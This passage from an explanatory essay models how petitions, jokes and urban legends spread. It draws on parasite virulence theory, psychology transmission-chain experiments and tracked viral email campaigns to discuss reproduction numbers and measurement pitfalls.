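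### The largest R is not always the fastest

R measures growth per round, so selecting content by R may give different results from selecting it by growth over a fixed period. Suppose two jokes each start with one person. The first has R = 1.5 and people pass it on after a day, so after 30 days it has gone through 30 rounds, and the last has 1.5³⁰ carriers, or about 190,000. The second has R = 3, but people take ten days to pass it on, so after 30 days it has gone through three rounds, and the last has 3³ = 27 carriers.

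The daily growth factor is R^(1/T), where T is the number of days per round. That is 1.5 for the first joke and about 1.12 for the second. An optimiser that picks whatever has spread most by the end of the month will choose the first joke, although the second spreads to more people per carrier. By the final-size equation, the second joke eventually reaches 94% of a limited population, and the first reaches 58%.

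Speed becomes a disadvantage when content is fading. If R = 0.8, 100 carriers shrink to about 11 in ten days if each round takes one day, but only to 80 if a round takes ten days. *Selection for infectivity profiles in slow and fast epidemics* (Blanquart, Hozé and colleagues, 2022) finds the same pattern in a model of virus variants. Among variants with equal R, the one with the shorter average time between infections gains share of infections while the epidemic grows and loses it while the epidemic declines.

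Speed can also depend on how a campaign reaches a given value of one factor. Urging signers to post every day may get more shares per day, but they will tire of it sooner. The same t can come from a short burst or from months of occasional posts.

### The virulence trade-off

Evolutionary biologists study a similar choice in parasites. Virulence is the harm a parasite does to its host, and most models measure it as the rate at which the infection kills. As Alizon, Hurford and colleagues (2009) recount in *Virulence evolution and the trade-off hypothesis*, biologists once commonly believed that parasites should always evolve towards harmlessness. The trade-off hypothesis replaced this idea with a balance between two effects. A parasite that multiplies faster inside its host is more infectious, but it also kills the host sooner, which leaves it less time to spread.

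Anderson and May (1982) applied this reasoning to the myxoma virus in Australian rabbits. Using data on strains of different severity, they calculated that virulence could be expected to evolve to an intermediate value, which appeared to match observations. They concluded that the interplay of virulence and transmission allows many endpoints, and didn't present the intermediate value as a general law.

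In the simplest model, R0, the value of R when the whole population can still catch the disease, is a rate times a duration:

R0 = b / (m + v)

Here b is the number of new infections that one infected host causes per day, v is the daily death rate from the disease, and m is the daily rate at which infections end for other reasons, such as recovery. The average infection lasts 1/(m + v) days. If b rises with v, the same rule applies as for the petition: R0 is highest where the next small rise in v increases b by the same percentage as it shortens the infection.

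The next table uses invented numbers, with m = 0.1 per day and b proportional to the square root of v, so quadrupling virulence doubles the rate of infection. Early in an epidemic, the number of infected hosts grows at a daily rate of b − (m + v), the rate of new infections minus the rate at which infections end.

| Death rate from the disease, v | Average duration | New infections per day, b | R0 | Early growth rate per day |
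|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 8 days | 0.25 | 2.0 | 0.125 |
| 0.1 | 5 days | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.3 |
| 0.4 | 2 days | 1 | 2.0 | 0.5 |

The middle strain has the highest R0, but the deadliest one grows fastest at first. Visher, Evensen and colleagues note in *The three Ts of virulence evolution during zoonotic emergence* (2021) that intermediate virulence is best only if transmission levels off as virulence rises. If transmission were proportional to virulence, R0 would keep rising with virulence, and theory would predict maximum virulence.

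Berngruber, Froissart and colleagues tested the prediction about early growth with a virus that infects bacteria (*Evolution of Virulence in Emerging Epidemics*, 2013). They compared the ordinary virus, which can lie dormant in its host, with a more virulent mutant. The mutant did much better at the start of the epidemic but lost out as more of the bacteria became infected. In *Transient virulence of emerging pathogens* (2009), Bolker, Nanda and Shah likewise argue that epidemic growth selects for higher virulence, which may peak near the beginning.

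Evidence for the trade-off itself is more mixed. Cressler, McLeod and colleagues (2015), in *The adaptive evolution of virulence*, call direct demonstrations surprisingly uncommon and note that few experiments measure the death, transmission and recovery rates that the models use. The myxoma case is hard to interpret because the rabbits evolved too. Visher and colleagues are more positive and list studies of malaria, HIV and a butterfly parasite, among others, in which R0 peaks at intermediate virulence. Among viruses that recently jumped from animals to people, very high virulence goes with a lower R0. The expected drop in R0 at very low virulence doesn't show up in those data, perhaps because nobody notices a mild virus that infects a few people and disappears. Studies of content that start from known successes could similarly miss content that reached a few people and stopped spreading.

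Visher and colleagues also explain why a trade-off may not apply at first. A virus that is new to humans is usually badly adapted to them, so some mutations can improve transmission without worsening another trait. A gain in one trait requires a loss in another only after those mutations have run out. Similarly, a clearer headline on a badly written petition may increase both readers and signatures, so an optimiser for either would make the change. Once such easy improvements run out, optimising for readers and optimising for signatures start to favour different changes.

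### When selection does not maximise R

An organiser can maximise R by testing several drafts and publishing the one with the highest R. When many versions compete for the same people, no one makes that choice, and the version with the highest R doesn't necessarily win. *Beyond R0 Maximisation* (Lion and Metz, 2018) argues that among pathogens, the strain with the highest R0 rarely wins.

Competition between strains depends on whether a rare new strain can grow in a population that an established strain has already changed. In the simplest model, the strain with the higher R0 wins. An established strain with R0 = 2.5 settles at the level where 40% of hosts are susceptible, because each case then causes one more (2.5 × 0.4 = 1). A new strain with R0 = 2 would cause 0.8 cases per case and die out, while one with R0 = 3 would cause 1.2 and take over. The winner would then reduce the susceptible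 share to one in three, and the process ends with the strain that can survive on the fewest susceptible hosts.

The argument works because the established strain affects its rivals through a single number, the share of hosts still susceptible, which multiplies every strain's R0. Lion and Metz show that selection maximises R0 only when the environment acts in this simple way. They go through several realistic features that break the condition:

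- If one strain can displace another inside a host, strains that compete well within hosts gain an advantage. Virulence then typically ends up above the level that maximises R0.
- If recovery from one strain gives little protection against very different strains, the population can split into virulent and mild strains that coexist. Maximising R0 would leave only one.
- If parents also pass the disease to their offspring, virulence tends to end up below the level that maximises R0.
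- If hosts infect mainly their neighbours, a very infectious strain finds fewer susceptible hosts around it than a less infectious one does.

Online content probably has counterparts to most of these. A new slogan can replace an old one in someone's mind, and a person who is tired of one joke may still enjoy a different one. People who share constantly may have friends who have already seen everything. R measured on a fresh audience therefore doesn't reliably predict which version will last against competitors.

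The size of the error from maximising R0 depends on the shape of the trade-off between virulence and transmission. If transmission levels off sharply near the best level of virulence, the error is small. If the curve is almost straight there, a small change in the environment can move the endpoint a long way.

### Errors in the score

The analysis so far assumes that the optimiser has the true value of each factor. In practice it has only estimates, and picking the highest estimate favours versions that were overestimated by chance.

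Suppose the organisers test 100 wordings whose true R averages 1.2 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and each test adds a random error with a standard deviation of 0.2. If both are normally distributed, the top-scoring wording will measure about 1.76 on average, but its true R will average only about 1.31. Four-fifths of the apparent gain is luck, because four-fifths of the variance in the scores comes from error. Testing more wordings raises the top score further, but four-fifths of that increase is luck too.

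Rare large errors are worse, and an optimiser that searches harder is more likely to find one. Suppose a fault in the counting software multiplies the score by ten for one wording in a thousand. An organiser who tests ten wordings has about a 1% chance of including a faulty one. With 5,000 wordings the chance is over 99%, and the faulty wording will almost certainly come first whatever its real R.

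Errors in the factors can compound or cancel. If separate studies each overestimate one of the four factors by 10%, the product is 46% too high. But if all four factors come from the same set of counts, errors in the intermediate counts cancel. A survey that found only three of the original petition's five keepers would put retention at 0.3 and conversion at 0.5, both wrong, but R would still be correct. An optimiser scored on conversion would gain by making keepers harder to count, but the product wouldn't change.

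Estimates of R can still be wrong because of assumptions about timing. Blanquart and colleagues point out that many estimates for COVID-19 variants assumed the same time between infections for every variant. Under that assumption, the Alpha variant's estimated advantage in R in the United Kingdom fell from 89% in December to 54% by mid-January. Similarly, an optimiser that infers R from growth would overestimate R for content that people merely pass on sooner.

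A measure can also count the wrong thing. Immorlica and colleagues give the example of Twitter's engagement score, which included both plain retweets and retweets with an added comment. Creators could earn plain retweets through better content, or get retweets with comments more easily by using offensive or sensational language. Anyone who treated retweets as a sign of approval would also count people who shared a post to condemn it.

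Repeating the test on new readers corrects for luck. The winning wording from the 100 would score about 1.31 on average the second time, close to its true value. Repeating the test wouldn't help with the retweets, since angry readers would share the post in the second test too.

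## Laboratory experiments that separate the stages

Psychologists usually study the spread of stories with a transmission chain, a method Frederic Bartlett introduced in 1932. One person reads a story and writes down what they remember, the next person reads that version and does the same, and the researchers check which parts are left at the end.

A chain of this kind measures little besides retention, because the experimenter has in effect fixed exposure and onward transmission. Everyone has to read the story and write it down, even if they would otherwise have ignored it or decided it wasn't worth repeating.

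Eriksson and Coultas (2014), in *Corpses, maggots, poodles and rats*, proposed testing three phases separately: choosing to receive a story, storing and retrieving it from memory, and choosing to pass it on. Choosing to receive is part of exposure, and memory is closest to retention. Choosing to pass on is closest to onward transmission, but it covers everyone who has read the story, including people who think it is nonsense. None of the phases measures conversion, so the experiments provide more information about S, the number of new keepers per keeper, than about R.

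### Disgusting stories

Eriksson and Coultas used urban legends, made-up stories that people tell as true, and wrote a more disgusting and a less disgusting version of each. Teaching slides from the Cultural Evolution Society give an example in which a woman called Jasmine has been baking. In the more disgusting version, she goes back to the kitchen and finds maggots in the flour she used. In the other, she tastes the cake mix and finds it better than ever.

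In one experiment, people retold stories from memory. In another, they chose which stories to read and which to pass along. The disgusting versions survived further down the chain in both experiments, so disgust helped stories get read, remembered and passed along.

Because the stages multiply, a story with a hypothetical 20% advantage at each of the three would reach 73% more people per round.

The Jasmine example also has a weakness because its less disgusting ending is pleasant rather than neutral. A difference between the two versions could therefore come mainly from a preference for bad news over good news rather than from disgust.

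The advantage of disgusting stories doesn't hold everywhere either. *Cross-Cultural Differences in Emotional Selection on Transmission of Information* (Eriksson, Coultas and de Barra, 2016) reports online studies with Americans and Indians. Americans favoured stories with rats and maggots, but Indians didn't. The Indian participants tended to be more interested than the Americans in happy surprises and good news, such as the opening of a new public facility. The values of e, k and t therefore depend on both the story and the audience.

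### Social and survival information

Disgust may help a legend spread, and evolutionary psychology suggests two other candidates. People should favour information about other people's relationships if human intelligence evolved to handle life in complicated groups, and information about dangers and food if memory evolved to keep people alive.

Stubbersfield, Tehrani and Flynn (2015), in *Serial killers, spiders and cybersex*, compared the two at each phase. They had 106 people rate 17 legends and then picked six:

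- Two contained survival information: steroids in chicken give women cysts, and spiders nest in a woman's unwashed beehive hairdo and kill her.
- Two contained social information: a man waits naked for his secretary and gets a surprise birthday party, and a student discovers that her online lover is her father.
- Two combined them: a gang attacks a little boy as an initiation, and a serial killer lures women outdoors with a recording of a crying baby.

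The comparison text described how Cheddar Gorge formed. All the texts were about 90 words long and made five or six central points.

Sixty people took part in 20 chains of three. Each person read a text on a computer. On the next page, they typed what they remembered, and then they moved on to the next text. Nobody knew that a text might have come from another participant or that someone else would read their version.

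Stubbersfield and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the results. Converting its coefficients into percentages gives the chance that a typical participant correctly reproduced any one of the original central points:

| Text | First person | Second person | Third person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social legend | 97% | 91% | 82% |
| Combined legend | 97% | 91% | 82% |
| Survival legend | 88% | 68% | 49% |
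| Cheddar Gorge | 56% | 28% | 15% |

All the legends did better than the passage about the gorge, and the social legends did better than the survival ones. Adding survival information to a social story did not help further. The gap was modest after one person and large after three, because each person could pass on only what they had received from the previous one.

The table shows a share of details, while k is a share of people, so the table doesn't quite measure k. Someone who has forgotten two points out of five may still be able to tell the story. The participants also wrote their versions immediately after reading, whereas people who hear a story at work on Monday and tell it on Friday have much more time to forget it.

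### How little a null result from 30 people shows

For the other two phases, Stubbersfield and colleagues had 30 psychology students rank six headlines by how much they wanted to read each story, then read all six legends and rank them by how much they wanted to pass them on. The type of legend made no significant difference to either ranking. Taken at face value, this means social information helps a story spread only by making it easier to remember.

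But both results narrowly missed the conventional 5% cutoff for significance. If the types were equally popular, chance would produce differences this large about 6% of the time for reading and 7% for passing on. Both results would have been significant if 34 students had ranked the legends in the same proportions.

A study this small will usually miss differences that greatly affect spread. Suppose 60% of people would choose a social legend over a survival one. In a simple preference test with 30 people, that preference is significant only if at least 21 choose the social legend, which happens about 18% of the time. Yet a 60–40 split gives the social legend 50% more readers, enough to raise R from 0.8 to 1.2 if everything else is equal. Even with a 70–30 split, the test would miss the preference about four times in ten.

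The students' rankings also differed more within types than between them. In the rankings for reading, where 1 is the best, the two social headlines averaged 2.8 (cybersex) and 4.2 (birthday), and the two survival headlines averaged 3.0 (spiders) and 4.8 (chicken). The averages for the three types ranged only from 3.1 for the combined legends to 3.9 for the survival ones. With two stories of each type, it is hard to know whether a difference between types comes from the kind of information or from the particular stories. The recall experiment used the same six stories, so it has the same problem, even though its result was significant.

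Finally, the students had no ordinary text, such as Cheddar Gorge, to rank, so the experiment could not have detected even a large advantage of both types of information over such material at these phases.

### The same stories retold and shared

*From Storytelling to Facebook* (Acerbi, 2022) reports a much larger comparison. Acerbi wrote three short stories, each in two versions that differed in one detail, which was negative, threatening or disgusting in one version and neutral in the other. In the disgust story, an infection spreads through a hospital either by contact with contaminated faeces in the toilets or by people touching each other.

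For the memory phase, 1,080 people formed 360 chains of three. For the sharing phase, another 1,200 people read one version of each story and said whether they would share it. Half imagined posting anonymously on a large network such as Reddit, and half imagined sharing with friends on their favourite social media.

Acerbi scored the chains by how much of the whole story survived, on the assumption that one attractive detail makes the whole story more attractive. He also ran the analysis on the key detail alone. The choice of score changed two of the three results:

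| Altered detail | Retelling, whole story scored | Retelling, key detail scored | Sharing anonymously | Sharing with friends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | Advantage | Advantage | Advantage | Advantage |
| Threatening | Advantage | No clear difference | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Disgusting | No clear difference | Advantage | Disadvantage | No clear difference |

The right score depends on what people must remember for the content to work. Readers of a petition about a filthy hospital may remember the faeces vividly but forget that there was anything to sign. Scoring recall of the faeces would make the petition look very memorable, but k depends on whether people remember the request.

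Only negative content did well throughout. The odds of sharing the negative version were about 1.9 times those of sharing the neutral version when people posted anonymously, and 1.8 times when they shared with friends. This may be due as much to the particular stories as to negativity, because readers' ratings of the two versions differed more for the negative story than for the other two.

Threatening details help people remember a story, but there is only weak evidence that they don't also make people share it, so the result may not cleanly separate the stages. People were slightly more willing to share the threatening version. For the anonymous figures, the range of compatible effects, calculated from the published p-value, runs from 12% lower odds of sharing to about 80% higher, even with 600 people per condition.

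Acerbi suggests that a story's content may matter less when people share it by clicking a button than when they have to retell it. To retell a story, people have to understand and remember it, and each of those steps favors some kinds of content, but someone who clicks "share" can skip both. This would help explain why false news, which often has all the traits that do well in memory experiments, reaches fewer people online than one might expect.

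### Which content helps at which phase

Stubbersfield (2022), in *Content biases in three phases of cultural transmission*, reviewed the experiments phase by phase and added research on attention, memory and communication. A content bias is a tendency to favour information because of what it contains rather than who says it. The table summarises his findings. Minimally counterintuitive stories are mostly ordinary but have a few elements that break basic expectations, such as a ghost that walks through walls.

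| Content | Choosing to receive | Remembering | Choosing to pass on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | Attracts attention, with a little evidence that people choose it | Usually an advantage, but it varies with age and other differences | Depends on the audience |
| Threatening | Attracts attention, more in some people than in others | An advantage, but a smaller one than for social information | Mixed |
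| Social | Little direct evidence | An advantage | Little direct evidence |
| Fits a stereotype | Conflicting | Individuals remember exceptions slightly better, but chains tend to preserve the stereotype | An advantage, depending on what people expect of their audience |
| Minimally counterintuitive | Not reviewed | An advantage, at least when the odd element fits the story | Not reviewed |

Stubbersfield tentatively concludes that threatening and negative content benefits mainly from attention and memory, while positive and stereotypical content benefits mainly when people decide what to pass on. He finds this plausible on evolutionary grounds because noticing danger helps people survive, while pleasant and familiar stories help them get along.

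The first column needs some care, because people can notice something without choosing it. They spot an unpleasant picture quickly, for example, but may then look away. Asking people what they would like to read also has problems. In *Consumer Demand for Cynical and Negative News Frames*, Trussler and Soroka recorded both the news stories people selected in a laboratory and the preferences they stated in a survey, to compare the two.

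Stereotypes are the best example of how one stage can change the outcome. On balance, people remember surprising exceptions to a stereotype, such as a clumsy ballerina, slightly better than details that fit it. From experiments on individual memory, we would therefore expect retelling to favour the exceptions. But Lyons and Kashima (2006) found that chains of people retelling a story favoured details that fitted the stereotype when participants were communicating the story to someone else, and not when they were simply recalling it. People who want others to understand them seem to tell the version that others expect.

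### The audience

Six online studies in the United States provide the strongest evidence against a general preference for spreading bad news (van Leeuwen, Parren and colleagues, 2018, *Individual choose-to-transmit decisions*). When people chose between short texts, they more often passed on positive, calm ones than negative, exciting ones about threats and social interactions. They were more willing to share texts that triggered disgust, fear, anger or sadness with a friend than with a stranger or someone they disliked.

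The result conflicts with an experiment by Blaine and Boyer (2018), in which people selected items to pass along a chain without having to remember anything. They were more likely to share threatening items than positive, neutral or other negative ones.

The audience may be part of the explanation. As Stubbersfield recounts, Fay and colleagues (2021) found an advantage for negative content when the recipient was absent, but none when the recipient was present, as in a conversation. People are generally reluctant to bring up disgusting subjects, such as maggots, with a new acquaintance. They also prefer to tell members of their own group negative rumours about that group, and to tell outsiders positive rumours about the outsiders' group.

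So t depends on the setting as well as the content. The same person might readily share a horror story in a group chat but never share it at work. Organisers who test how often people share a petition in one setting can't assume the result will hold in another.

A loss at another stage can also cancel an advantage in memory. Suppose a frightening version of the petition raises both retention and conversion by 20% but makes signers 30% less likely to post it under their own names. R changes by a factor of 1.2 × 1.2 × 0.7 = 1.008, so the frightening version spreads almost exactly as well as the original, even though it would clearly do better in a transmission chain experiment.

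### Multiplying results from separate experiments

Multiplying the advantages found at each stage in these experiments works only if each stage is measured among the people who got through the one before. In the experiments, people usually say whether they would pass on a story that the experimenter made them read, but many of them would never have opened it in ordinary life.

Say half the people who see a headline are horror fans. Fans read the story 80% of the time and, having read it, share it 50% of the time. Everyone else reads it 20% of the time and shares it 10% of the time. An experiment on reading would find an average of 50%, and an experiment that made everyone read the story would find that 30% share it. Multiplying gives 15%. But the real figure is 21%, because most of the people who choose to read the story are fans:

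0.5 × (0.8 × 0.5) + 0.5 × (0.2 × 0.1) = 0.21

The numbers are invented, but people do differ in this way. Stubbersfield cites research showing that people who score high on morbid curiosity are more likely to choose horror films and thrillers. If the people most eager to read something were the least willing to be seen sharing it, the error would be in the opposite direction.

The simplest remedy would be to have the same people go through all the stages in order. They would choose a headline, read the story, come back a week later and decide whether to tell someone. This would require many participants, because few would reach the last step. If half choose the story, half of those remember it and a fifth of those pass it on, only 50 of 1,000 participants will share it.

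### Believing and sharing

The three phases leave out belief, but some researchers have studied it separately. Fessler, Pisor and Navarrete (2014), in *Negatively-Biased Credulity and the Cultural Evolution of Beliefs*, argue that people believe information about hazards more readily than information about benefits. Stubbersfield describes a follow-up in which the effect was stronger in people who see the world as dangerous. He also cites work that found people consider a source more competent when it mentions a threat.

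So negative content may have an advantage in conversion as well as in memory, but that doesn't establish that people share it more. In *Emotional Selection in Memes* (2001), Heath, Bell and Sternberg found that people were more willing to pass on urban legends the more disgusting they were, even after allowing for how true the legends seemed. Two equally believable stories can therefore differ in how often people repeat them.

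An experiment by Altay and Mercier (2020), which Stubbersfield also describes, separated memory from sharing for pro-vaccination arguments. Positive wording made people more willing to share the arguments but didn't make them easier to remember.

Belief affects sharing in some cases. People may hold back information they doubt, and several researchers think people are reluctant to share false news because it damages the sharer's reputation. But people also pass on stories for other reasons. Stubbersfield and colleagues selected their legends with a questionnaire that had separate questions on how likely someone would be to pass each one on as a true story, an interesting story and a funny story. A person who finds the spider legend ridiculous could answer 1 out of 7 to the first question and 7 to the last.

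Estimating S therefore requires both t1, the sharing rate of people who accept the content, and t0, the rate of those who don't. Researchers would have to ask each participant whether they believe a story and whether they would share it, without letting the first answer influence the second. For example, someone who has just said a story is false may be embarrassed to say they'd share it. Neither Acerbi's sharing experiment nor the students' rankings compared believers with non-believers.

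Both also relied on what people said they would do. Acerbi cites evidence from Mosleh, Pennycook and Rand (2020) that stated willingness to share political news articles correlates with actual sharing on Twitter. That correlation is enough to rank one article above another but not to estimate t, since people could share a tenth as often as they say and the ranking would be the same.

### Rebuilding instead of copying

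All of this assumes that people pass on the same content they received. The anthropologist Dan Sperber and others who work on cultural attraction theory dispute that. They argue that people rebuild a story more than they copy it, starting from the parts they noticed and filling the gaps with what they already know and expect. Different people's versions then drift towards the same few forms, called attractors, because people's minds are alike in the relevant ways. A form can become common because retellings keep turning into it, even if it spreads no better than other forms.

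In the 2015 recall chains, the legend about the little boy ended by saying that he had "apparently" been attacked in a gang initiation. In most chains "apparently" was gone by the second person, which turned a guess into a statement of fact. "Attacked" became "stabbed" in two chains and "murdered" in another. In the birthday legend, one participant accidentally turned the boss into a woman. The next participant turned her back into a man without having seen the original, so people were doing more than copying the version they received.

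In *The sky is falling* (2016), Bebbington, MacLeod and colleagues found that ambiguous events tended to become negative as people retold them. Chains of retellings that preserved more of the clearly negative events also turned more of the ambiguous ones negative, so memory and reconstruction both made the stories more negative.

Changes made in retelling can distort estimates of R. Suppose the "attacked" and "stabbed" versions of the legend both have R = 1.2. Each retelling changes "attacked" to "stabbed" 30% of the time and "stabbed" to "attacked" 5% of the time. If everyone starts with "attacked", the share of new tellings that say "stabbed" is 30% after one round, about 50% after two and 62% after three, and it levels off at 86%. Someone who only counted versions would conclude that "stabbed" spreads better, even though the two spread equally well.

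Rebuilding also makes it unclear whether R should count only faithful copies or all versions of a story. If the original version has R = 1.4 and 30% of its retellings change it, each faithful copy leads to only 1.4 × 0.7 = 0.98 new faithful copies, so the original version dies out while the story as a whole grows. Counting all versions together gives an R for the whole story, but that R will change from round to round if some versions spread better than others.

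Stubbersfield, Flynn and Tehrani (2017) treat "content biases" and "factors of attraction" as two names for the same thing. For many purposes they're right, because a preference for negative details predicts more negative stories whether people forget the other details or replace them. The distinction matters when a particular message has to arrive intact, such as when a health agency needs people to remember the right dose.

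Another reply is that much online sharing involves no rebuilding from memory. *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media* contrasts retelling from memory with digital transmission, which can reproduce information exactly. A retweet, for example, leaves the original post unchanged. Stubbersfield similarly distinguishes memory, which can transform content, from choosing what to read or share, which mostly selects among existing versions. The four-factor formula should therefore fit links and reposts better than gossip.

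But even online, people can change content before passing it on. In one of van Leeuwen and colleagues' studies, people preferred to pass on stories that they had modified themselves. If that holds outside the laboratory, content that invites changes, such as a meme with a blank space for a caption, may make up for lost accuracy with higher onward transmission (t).

Rebuilding can even keep R steady as a rumour moves further from whoever saw the event. *It happened to a friend of a friend* describes experiments in which people reported where they had got a rumour and often shortened the path. Among 232 reports that mentioned a credible source, 70% put that source exactly two links away. Among 462 that didn't, 74% gave a single link. A rumour that has passed through twenty people can therefore still arrive as something a friend heard from someone who knows, giving the twentieth listener no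 more reason to doubt it than the second.

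## Tracked campaigns and field experiments on sharing

In an email campaign, people decide for themselves whether to open a message and whether to forward it. If they forward it through a form on the organiser's website, the organiser gets a record of who invited whom. Researchers can use this record to count how many people each participant brings in, instead of studying each step on a different group of volunteers.

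### A campaign that began just above the threshold

The email campaign that van der Lans and colleagues studied ran for 36 days in April and May 2005. A large financial services company wanted to reach highly educated people in their twenties. Visitors to the campaign website played a game that gave them a career profile, and were guaranteed a prize if they filled in a form with personal details. They then learned they could win bigger prizes by inviting friends. By the last day, 228,351 people had taken part.

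The campaign's five stages, from receiving an invitation to inviting friends, roughly match the four factors. Each email goes to one person, so exposure (e) is the chance that someone new reads it. Clicking is closest to retention, since a reader must remember the invitation long enough to act on it. Taking part is conversion, and onward transmission is the number of emails each participant sends.

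Participants sent 4.15 emails each on average and 26% of recipients joined, so R began at 1.08. A 10% loss at any stage, whether from a duller subject line, a slower website or a less attractive prize for inviting friends, would have cut this to 0.97. R would also have been below 1 if one participant in three had sent one fewer email.

Emails to people who had already been invited or taken part probably explain only part of R's later fall to 0.87. They averaged 7.6% of all emails, and the fitted curve implies a share of about 10% by the end, which would lower R only to about 0.97. Participants also became less active, sending an average of 4.59 emails each in the first week but 4.15 over the whole campaign, so later participants must have averaged less than 4.15.

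The record of individual behaviour made early forecasts possible. Using data from only the first 14 days, van der Lans and colleagues estimated how many emails people sent, how many recipients joined and how long they took. From these estimates they forecast a total of 221,429 participants, which was 3% too low. They also fitted an extended version of the Bass model, a standard model of how new products spread, to the total number of participants over time, and it forecast 134,682. Multiplying the measured steps therefore worked well here, but this is only one campaign.

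### The stages that nobody stored

Without data on reading or clicking, nobody can split the 26% into its three steps. The rates multiply to 26% whether 90% of friends read the email, 80% of readers clicked and 36% of visitors took part, or 36% read the email, 80% of readers clicked and 90% of visitors took part.

The company should improve its website in the first case and write a better subject line in the second. Raising the weak stage from 36% to 72% would double R in either case, but the company could not tell which stage was weak.

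The company bought 6,400 clicks on banner advertisements, and 2,200 of these visitors (34%) took part. They had already reached the website, so the 34% measures only the last stage. If friends who clicked on an invitation had joined at the same rate, about 76% of all invitations would have led to a click. That seems very high, so the friends who clicked were probably keener than the banner visitors.

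For the same reason, the 34% for banners isn't comparable with the 26% for friends' emails. The banner figure leaves out everyone who saw the banner and ignored it, while the email figure includes people who never opened the email.

Emails from the company converted 12% of recipients, less than half the rate for emails from friends. Trust may explain part of this difference, but friends could also pick people who would enjoy a career game, while the company wrote to people who had agreed to receive promotional emails.

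### Reproduction numbers below 1

Watts and colleagues report much lower values of R. Three of their campaigns used ForwardTrack, software that showed participants how many friends, and friends of friends, had joined because of them. One was a petition for gun control, started by Tom Mauser, whose son was killed in the Columbine shootings. Another promoted Tide Coldwater, a detergent for washing in cold water. In the third, the cable channel Oxygen Network promised the Hurricane Katrina relief effort a dollar for each participant, up to $25,000.

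The first three columns of figures below come from the published table. The last two are calculated from its counts for each round.

| Campaign | Seeds | Total reached | R | New people per seed | New people per later participant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tide Coldwater | 960,954 | 1,001,633 | 0.041 | 0.036 | 0.15 |
| Tom's Petition | 22,582 | 54,172 | 0.583 | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| Katrina benefit | 7,064 | 30,608 | 0.769 | 0.75 | 0.77 |

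The published values of R match the total-reach formula from the first section, rearranged as R = 1 − N/T. This formula always gives a value below 1 for a campaign that has ended, even if it grew rapidly at first. About 6,500 people joined the financial services campaign through its own emails and banners or in the three days before it began advertising. With 228,351 total participants, the formula gives R = 0.97, although R started at 1.08.

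The ForwardTrack campaigns seem to have stayed below the threshold, and their round-by-round counts are better evidence of this than their totals. Each recorded round was smaller than the one before, apart from a final figure for Tom's Petition that combines several rounds.

A single R also doesn't show the difference between seeds and later participants. People who heard about Tide Coldwater from a friend brought in about four times as many new people as the seeds did. The gap was smaller for the petition, though in the same direction, and there was hardly any gap for the Katrina campaign. People who respond to a mass mailing may be less interested than people whose friends chose to contact them. Technical problems, including overloaded servers, also held back the Tide campaign.

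*Affinity Paths and Information Diffusion in Social Networks* (2011) reports similar evidence from a viral email campaign with a fixed message, in which forwarders were steadily more active the further the message moved from its seeds. Selection may explain some of this, because a message gets far from its seeds mainly through groups of friends who like forwarding it. The retweet studies described in the first section found the opposite at the first step, where original posts drew more retweets than later shares.

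It can be unclear who counts as a seed. Mauser reached 29 contacts. One of them was StopTheNRA, a campaign group that sent the petition to a large mailing list, and Watts and colleagues treat the 22,582 people it reached as the seeds. If the count started with Mauser, the petition would have one seed and more than 54,000 descendants, and the formula would give an R of almost exactly 1. Most of the difference comes from StopTheNRA's mailing, a single share with a very large e.

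### The case for a large seed

The Katrina campaign had the highest R and Tide Coldwater the lowest, but Tide Coldwater gained the most people through sharing, with 40,679. The petition gained 31,590 and the Katrina campaign 23,544.

This supports the advice of Watts and colleagues to buy a large seed. They doubt that a company can reliably design a message with R above 1. Experts at a contest for websites meant to spread from person to person failed to predict which of the 60 entries would get the most page views. Stories of viral success may also omit the advertising. Burger King's "subservient chicken" website reached millions of people, but it had been promoted by a national campaign with a television budget of several million dollars.

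In another test, the advertising agency JWT bought all the advertising space on the Huffington Post for a week and showed seven advertisements that readers could easily share. It paid for 30,175 views and got 188,669 more, bringing the total to more than seven times the number it had paid for. Estimates of R ranged from 0.508 to 0.972.

One advertisement accounted for 140,088 of the extra views, which raised that average considerably. The other six together got 2.9 times the views that JWT had paid for. Some of the extra views came from free publicity rather than sharing, so the estimates of R are too high as measures of sharing alone. There are no counts by round, so one of the advertisements might have started above the threshold.

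How much a larger seed adds depends on where the seeds come from. Van der Lans and colleagues used their model to predict the effect of more advertising from day 15 of the financial services campaign:

| Extra advertising | Predicted to join directly | Predicted extra participants by day 36 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 company emails | About 1,000 | 6,211 |
| 10,000 banner clicks | About 3,400 | 21,166 |

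In both rows, each person who joins directly leads to about 6.2 participants, counting that person, so the difference between the rows comes entirely from how many people join directly. The model assumes that people who came from a banner invite as many friends as everyone else, and the company didn't try either option. A banner click may also cost far more than an email, so the table can't show which option brings in more participants for the money.

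In *Seeding Viral Content*, a study of viral videos, Liu-Thompkins reports that the better the message, the less it needs a large seed. She recommends starting with people who have strong ties to the message's creator, and finds that people with a great many connections are not ideal seeds. Watts and colleagues argue that a big enough seed makes it unnecessary to look for influential individuals.

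### When two factors rise together

*Information diffusion epidemics in social networks* (Iribarren and Moro, 2007) analysed campaigns in eleven European countries that offered newsletter subscribers rewards for recruiting friends and colleagues. The campaigns reached 31,183 people. Only 8.8% of those who received a recommendation sent any themselves. Those who did sent an average of 2.96 each, so R, the average number sent per recipient, was about 0.26.

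They calculated the average size of a cascade in almost the same way as total reach, but let seeds differ from later participants:

average size = 1 + s / (1 − R)

Here s, the average number of recommendations a seed sends, was 2.51. The formula gives 4.39 people per cascade, and the actual average was 4.34. The formula was also accurate to within about 2% in each of four groups of countries.

In countries where a larger share of recipients forwarded the message, each of them also sent it to more people. Iribarren and Moro explain this by pointing out that the same person makes both decisions. Someone who likes the offer is more likely to recommend it, and will probably recommend it to more friends. If λ is the share who forward, the line they fitted for the number of emails each of them sends is

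emails per sender = 0.971 + 21.9 × λ

A 10% increase in λ would then raise R by about 17%, because each sender would also send more emails. If each sender kept sending 2.96 emails, R would reach 1 only when 34% of recipients forwarded the message. If the number of emails followed the fitted line instead, R would reach 1 at 19%. But the line is based on only four groups of countries, none with λ above 11%, so it is unknown whether it holds at 19%.

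The earlier calculations changed one factor at a time or assumed that a gain in one would reduce another. These campaigns suggest that a better offer can improve several factors at once. Raising the forwarding share by making the offer more attractive would probably also increase the number of emails, but raising it with a more prominent button might not.

People also forward unevenly, which averages don't show. About 2% of people sent more than ten recommendations, and one cascade in Spain grew to 122 people. If the number of recommendations had followed a Poisson distribution with the same average, a cascade that large would appear about once in a trillion seeds. The company could predict the average cascade fairly accurately but not which seed would start a big one.

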